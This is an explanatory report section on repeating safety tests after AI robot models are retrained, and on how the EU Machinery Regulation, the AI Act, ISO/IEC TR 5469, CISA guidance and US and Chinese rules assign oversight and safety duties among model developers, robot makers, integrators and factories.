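Retraining the model may change the path, speed or grip a robot uses for the same instruction, even if safety was part of the system's original design. Repeating every test after every update would be wasteful, but testing only whether the robot still completes its tasks would miss most of the danger. Which tests need repeating depends on how much each protection relies on the model.

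| Protection | What to repeat after an update |
|---|---|
| Scanner, protective stop, torque limit | A functional check, with a new assessment if speed, load, reach or tools change |
| Barrier filter or Simplex switch | Tests of how often it intervenes and what the model does next |
| Monitor based on the model's movements | Thresholds, and the choice of signal if the type of model has changed |
| Monitor that reads the model's internal features | Training and calibration |
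| Rule for when to ask a person | Calibration on new test cases |
| Refusals and recognition of semantic hazards | The full set of tests |
| Approved exits | Interruptions at random moments, with and without a load |

The proof behind a safety filter can still hold after the model is updated, because it covers any command. The rule for asking a person has to be set again, because its threshold comes from the old model's probabilities. A detector like *SAFE* also has to be redone, because a retrained network may produce quite different internal features.

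*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for supercomputer cooling, sets out steps for introducing a learned controller. The same steps would suit updates. Developers first test the controller in simulation with a safety layer, then connect it to real control hardware. Next they run it in shadow mode, where it receives live sensor data and calculates commands, but the system only logs these and compares them with the existing controller's. The new controller then takes over in stages. Shadow mode is less informative for a robot than for a cooling plant because the old model is still moving the arm, so the test doesn't show how the new one would respond to the results of its own mistakes.

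Small, targeted tests can find faults that an overall score does not reveal. Luo and colleagues found that some of their models predicted energy use well but ignored the AI's actions, because those actions had hardly varied in the historical data. They therefore wrote "unit tests" that changed a single setting, such as a chiller's temperature by half a degree Fahrenheit, and compared the predicted effect with what engineers expected. A robotics team could similarly turn a knife's blade towards a person in an otherwise identical scene and check that the robot changes its grip.

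Somebody also has to read the test results. When AECL submitted test data for a correction to the Therac-25's software, a government reviewer noticed that the table showed the correction having no effect. AECL explained that a technician had filled in the form wrongly. Leveson and Turner recommend recording the reasons for design decisions so that later changes don't undo them by accident. An engineer who wanted to raise a robot's speed limit after a successful update could then learn from the record that the limit is low because the arm carries hot liquids.

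No practical amount of testing between updates can establish that a new model is safe by itself. Suppose a company tests an update on ten robots for a 40-hour week and nothing dangerous happens. From those 400 hours, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that dangerous events occur less often than about once every 130 hours. Luo and colleagues retrained their cooling model every day, which was reasonable because the building had its own checks and occasional small violations were allowed. For a robot near people, frequent updates are a strong reason to use independent safety equipment, which doesn't need a new assessment each time the model's weights change.

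## What laws, standards and official guidance require

To make robots safer, regulators can prescribe parts of the design, such as a stop that works without the AI model, or let developers choose the design and require them to prove a low injury rate. Most laws combine these approaches, and people disagree about how much of each to use.

The best argument for prescribing parts is that an inspector can check them before anyone is at risk. If a law instead allowed one serious injury per ten million operating hours, a company would need about three times that long without such an injury, or 30 million hours, to prove that its robots complied, as with the person detector described earlier. A start-up with 50 robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, would need 300 years, while a rival with 10,000 robots would need 18 months. The rule would favour companies that already had large fleets, and people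 working beside the robots would be at risk during the test.

Supporters of outcome rules reply that rules prescribing specific parts suit the machines they were written for. *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap* (Hsu, 2026) argues that existing safety frameworks were designed for deterministic systems in controlled settings. A rule that every stop must cut the power would make a humanoid robot fall over. A robot can also have every prescribed part and still pour boiling water on someone's hand. Industry and academic speakers at a summit in Singapore in May 2026 pushed for continuous testing and monitoring instead of relying on one-time certification, according to MLex (2026). Grab, which is piloting delivery robots in Singapore, starts with simulation and a few robots before scaling up to hundreds.

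A similar dispute came up in April 2026 at the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). France objected that the draft revision of ISO 12100 would allow alternatives where fixed or interlocked guards are impractical, although EU law requires physical barriers. Some participants replied that guards shouldn't be the only way to comply.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

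The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. According to TÜV Nord's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, there is no transition period in which both apply. Many of the regulation's safety requirements describe a result and leave the design open. Harmonised standards, which the EU lists officially, describe designs in detail. If a manufacturer follows one, authorities presume that the machine meets the requirements the standard covers.

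The regulation requires that errors in the control system's logic not lead to hazardous situations. No vision-language-action (VLA) model is close to error-free, so a manufacturer could hardly meet this requirement without protection that works when the model is wrong. Although the regulation doesn't explicitly require a stop outside the model, in practice it therefore leads to much the same design that machine-safety engineers want.

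The rules on stopping make some allowance for machines that can't simply lose power. An emergency stop must act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and it may trigger protective movements, so a humanoid could perhaps crouch before stopping. After a normal stop, the machine must cut the energy to its actuators. If they have to stay powered for operational reasons, the machine must monitor and maintain the stopped condition. It also must not drop what it is holding.

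Further requirements apply to machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy:

- The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe.
- Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
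- Where relevant, the machine must communicate to operators what it is going to do and why.

The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover foreseeable hazards from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour. The first requirement in the list is hard for a general-purpose robot to meet, since doing whatever someone asks is barely a defined task. A manufacturer would probably have to list permitted tasks, tools and places.

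Other rules apply whether or not the machine's behaviour evolves. It must be impossible for the machine or its operators to change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. The machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of changes to that software. A log of safety software versions must cover the five years after each upload.

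If a scanner stops the arm and the VLA only moves it, the regulation's duty to record decisions doesn't cover the camera images and commands that led to a bad movement. The required records are only for showing a national authority, on request, that the machine complies, and the rule gives researchers no access to them for studying near misses.

### Supervising machines that move around

The regulation has separate rules for autonomous mobile machinery, which travels and works without an operator's constant involvement. Depending on the risk assessment, such a machine must work in an enclosed zone, detect nearby people and obstacles, or both.

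Where relevant, the machine must also have a supervisory function that sends information and alerts to a remote person. This supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state, and only when they can see its working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. If the supervisory function is inactive, the machine must not operate.

The control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when it is carrying out a supervisor's order. Preventing a collision within a second therefore doesn't depend on a remote person, which is consistent with the time budgets discussed earlier. The regulation sets no maximum number of machines per supervisor. Under a general rule on ergonomics, manufacturers are to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which is roughly what Uber expected of its test operator.

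### When an outside body must assess the AI

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but for some products they must involve a notified body, an independent organization that a government has designated to assess products. These products include safety components whose self-evolving behaviour relies on machine learning, and machines with such safety systems built in. For a built-in system, the obligation covers only that system. A learned detector that stops an arm may therefore need an outside assessment, while a VLA that only moves the arm does not.

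The regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour, so it is unclear whether the term covers only models that continue to learn after deployment or also models that finished learning beforehand. *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, by the testing and certification company Intertek (2025), favours the broad reading, under which a pre-trained model that adapts its behaviour during operation may count. Intertek would gain work from that reading, but there is a reasonable safety argument for it, since a network with fixed weights is no easier to check than one that keeps learning. The ordinary meaning of the words favours the narrow reading, because fixed weights don't evolve.

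Devices that detect people are on a second list. Manufacturers can assess these devices without a notified body only if they follow harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. In August 2026 EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) noted that harmonised standards for AI under the regulation were not yet available. Until they are, a manufacturer selling a person detector that uses machine learning will probably need a notified body under either reading.

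Official guidance is also late. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group approved four chapters of its guide on 5 November 2026, including one on cybersecurity. The editors have not agreed on the material about AI safety functions, and the guide won't be binding. Industry's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025) had already warned that companies and authorities might interpret the new requirements differently. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to assess risks against current technical standards in the meantime and to take the state of science and technology into account.

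### What the AI Act adds

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, override or disregard its output, and stop it in a safe state. The article also covers automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

However, the article no longer applies directly to machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few parts of the AI Act apply. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardization, describes the change as a late amendment that was contentious for a long time.

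| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies and the old directive ends |
| 2 August 2028 | Latest date for the new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation to apply |

For about eighteen months, machines may have to meet the Machinery Regulation's rules on evolving behaviour but not the AI Act's requirements on human oversight. Once the EU has listed harmonised standards written for the AI Act, manufacturers can use them to show that their high-risk AI complies.

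Even after 2028, the new requirements will cover only high-risk AI. Under the AI Act, AI in a machine is high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. The Digital Omnibus states that AI used only for automation or convenience has no safety function, but its definition of a safety component still includes any part whose failure endangers people, which could describe a VLA holding a knife. If a conventional scanner provides the protection and the machine needs no outside assessment, the VLA will probably not count as high-risk, and the oversight rules would then not cover it even though it controls the dangerous movements.

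The Commission's instructions also leave out Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires an organization using high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The instructions do cover human oversight, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Manufacturers will have to make oversight possible, but the user's duty to staff it properly will have to come from workplace law.

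### Sorting AI by its role in safety

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, classifies these cases more precisely, by how the AI affects safety and how well engineers can verify it. The examples below apply its usage levels to a robot arm.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes automatic decisions within a safety function | A model stops the arm when it detects a person |
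| A2 | Works within a safety system without making its decisions | A model checks the safety sensors for signs of wear |
| B1, B2 | Helps only in developing the safety system | A model drafts or tests the stop program |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A VLA moves the arm and changes how often the stop must act |
| D | Is outside and cannot affect the safety function | A separate model counts finished parts |

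B1 and B2 differ in whether the resulting function can make automatic decisions. The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can verify Class I with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, nobody has yet identified a sufficient set of methods.

A large VLA probably belongs in Class III today, so it is a poor choice for level A1. It may be acceptable at level C if the protective stop can handle everything the model does. The classification therefore supports the view that a model's position in the system can matter more than its test scores. But it helps little with semantic hazards, because it assumes that engineers have found a safety function that covers the danger.

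TR 5469 is guidance and sets no requirements. Its planned successor, TS 22440, has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The requirements should give notified bodies firmer criteria to assess against, although a technical specification is not law.

### Official guidance for industrial plants

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The guidance holds people responsible for functional safety and recommends keeping them involved in important decisions. It tells operators to plan for AI failures so that equipment can fall back to a safe way of working. It also advises that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these environments.

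An AI model could still propose a new furnace temperature under this guidance, provided that an operator and independent limits controlled what happened next. Code generation is harder to classify because a language model that writes a PLC program makes no decisions while the machine runs, but it has helped make a safety decision if the program contains an interlock. Treating such code as a draft for a safety engineer seems closest to the guidance. The principles are advice, so a company doesn't break the law merely by ignoring them.

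### The United States and China

US workplace law makes the employer responsible for most of the safety obligations. The regulator, OSHA, has no standard specifically for robots, but employers must guard dangerous machines and keep the workplace free of recognized hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. The American version of ISO 10218 is voluntary, but inspectors can use such standards as evidence that an industry recognizes a hazard. The rule on recognized hazards works less well for new kinds of failure. If an updated vision-language-action (VLA) model starts handing knives to people blade first, the employer may be able to argue that nobody had recognized the hazard. The integrator, who joins the robot, tools and safety equipment into a working cell, often knows more about the risks than the employer, but its duties to the employer come largely from contracts, voluntary standards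 and product liability.

China has put more emphasis on deployment. A Chinese robotics executive quoted by MLex describes Beijing's priorities as scale and commercialization, supported by government-backed test sites and funding. Under voluntary guidelines published in Shanghai in 2024, humanoid makers should protect human safety and dignity, set up risk warnings and emergency responses, and train users. These guidelines are much less specific than the EU's requirements. A national framework for humanoid standards, published in 2026, includes a part on safety and ethics. Such a framework mainly determines which standards to write, so robot makers still need the individual standards to find out what to build.

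### One robot arm, four companies

Suppose a European factory buys a VLA-driven arm in March 2027 to sort metal brackets. One company supplies the model and another the arm. An integrator adds a gripper, a safety-rated scanner and a safety controller, then sells the finished cell to the factory. The contract terms in the table are suggestions.

| Company | Main duties under EU law | What the contract should add |
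|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Usually none under the Machinery Regulation if it sells only a model with no safety function | Test results, known limits and advance notice of updates |
| Robot maker | Meet the relevant safety requirements and supply technical documents, assembly instructions and a declaration of incorporation | Stopping distances for different loads and speeds |
| Integrator | Assess the finished cell, make it comply, sign the declaration of conformity and attach the CE marking | The right to test and block updates |
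| Factory | Train workers, maintain the cell and assess workplace risks | Reports of near misses and no retraining without agreement |

The table is based on the assumption that the arm counts as partly completed machinery, because it can't perform a specific application until the integrator adds the rest. The integrator is then the manufacturer of the finished cell and must keep its technical file for at least ten years. Industrial robots are not on the lists of machinery that needs special assessment, so the integrator can assess this cell itself.

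The duties change if the companies divide the work differently. If the factory builds the cell for its own use, the factory becomes the manufacturer. If the model developer sells a person detector based on machine learning as a separate safety component, it becomes the manufacturer of that component and will probably need a notified body to assess it.

The developer's position is the weakest part of this arrangement. The integrator has to foresee what the model might do, but the Machinery Regulation doesn't oblige the developer of an ordinary VLA to share its training data or test results. Article 25 of the AI Act requires written agreements between the providers of high-risk AI and their suppliers, but the Commission's instructions for machinery also omit that article. Stanford Law School recommends that companies agree before deployment on access for testing, technical documents, the retention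 of evidence, cooperation after incidents and the authority to suspend operation. A large integrator can probably negotiate such terms, but a small one may have to accept whatever the developer offers. In that case, the small integrator should assume the worst about the model and rely more on the scanner, the fence and a weak arm.

### A model that changes after the assessment

Suppose the developer releases new weights in June, and the arm now swings brackets at head height. The regulation makes whoever carries out a "substantial modification" the new manufacturer, with all the duties that follow. A digital change can qualify, but only if it meets several conditions:

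1. The manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it.
2. It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
3. It makes new protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

The first condition excludes planned updates, so if the integrator foresaw regular new weights, installing them isn't a substantial modification. Safety then depends on how well the original risk assessment covered those updates. The integrator can assess a range of behaviour in advance, for example by showing that the scanner stops the arm in time at any speed its motors allow, but it can't assess every object that the arm might pick up under a future model.

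Under the third condition, whether a change counts as substantial depends on the remedy rather than the danger. If the factory retrains the model and the arm starts turning sharp edges towards workers, the risk has increased. But if restoring the old weights fixes this, no new guard is needed and the change may not count as substantial. If it doesn't, nobody has to repeat the integrator's pre-sale assessment, though the factory still has duties as an employer.

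The rule against hazardous changes to settings could close part of this gap if authorities treated a model's weights as settings. The integrator would then have to lock the weights, or at least block retraining that could create a hazard. The regulation doesn't mention weights, so the unfinished guidance needs to settle this too. Until then, the companies can require in their contract that a named person at the integrator repeat the relevant tests and sign the result before any new weights run on the arm.

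People have even less protection at home. The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment rules, and a humanoid robot sold to families might count as one. Even if the regulation covers it, owners who substantially modify it for their own use don't take on a manufacturer's duties, so an owner could retrain the robot without anyone having to assess the risk to the rest of the family.
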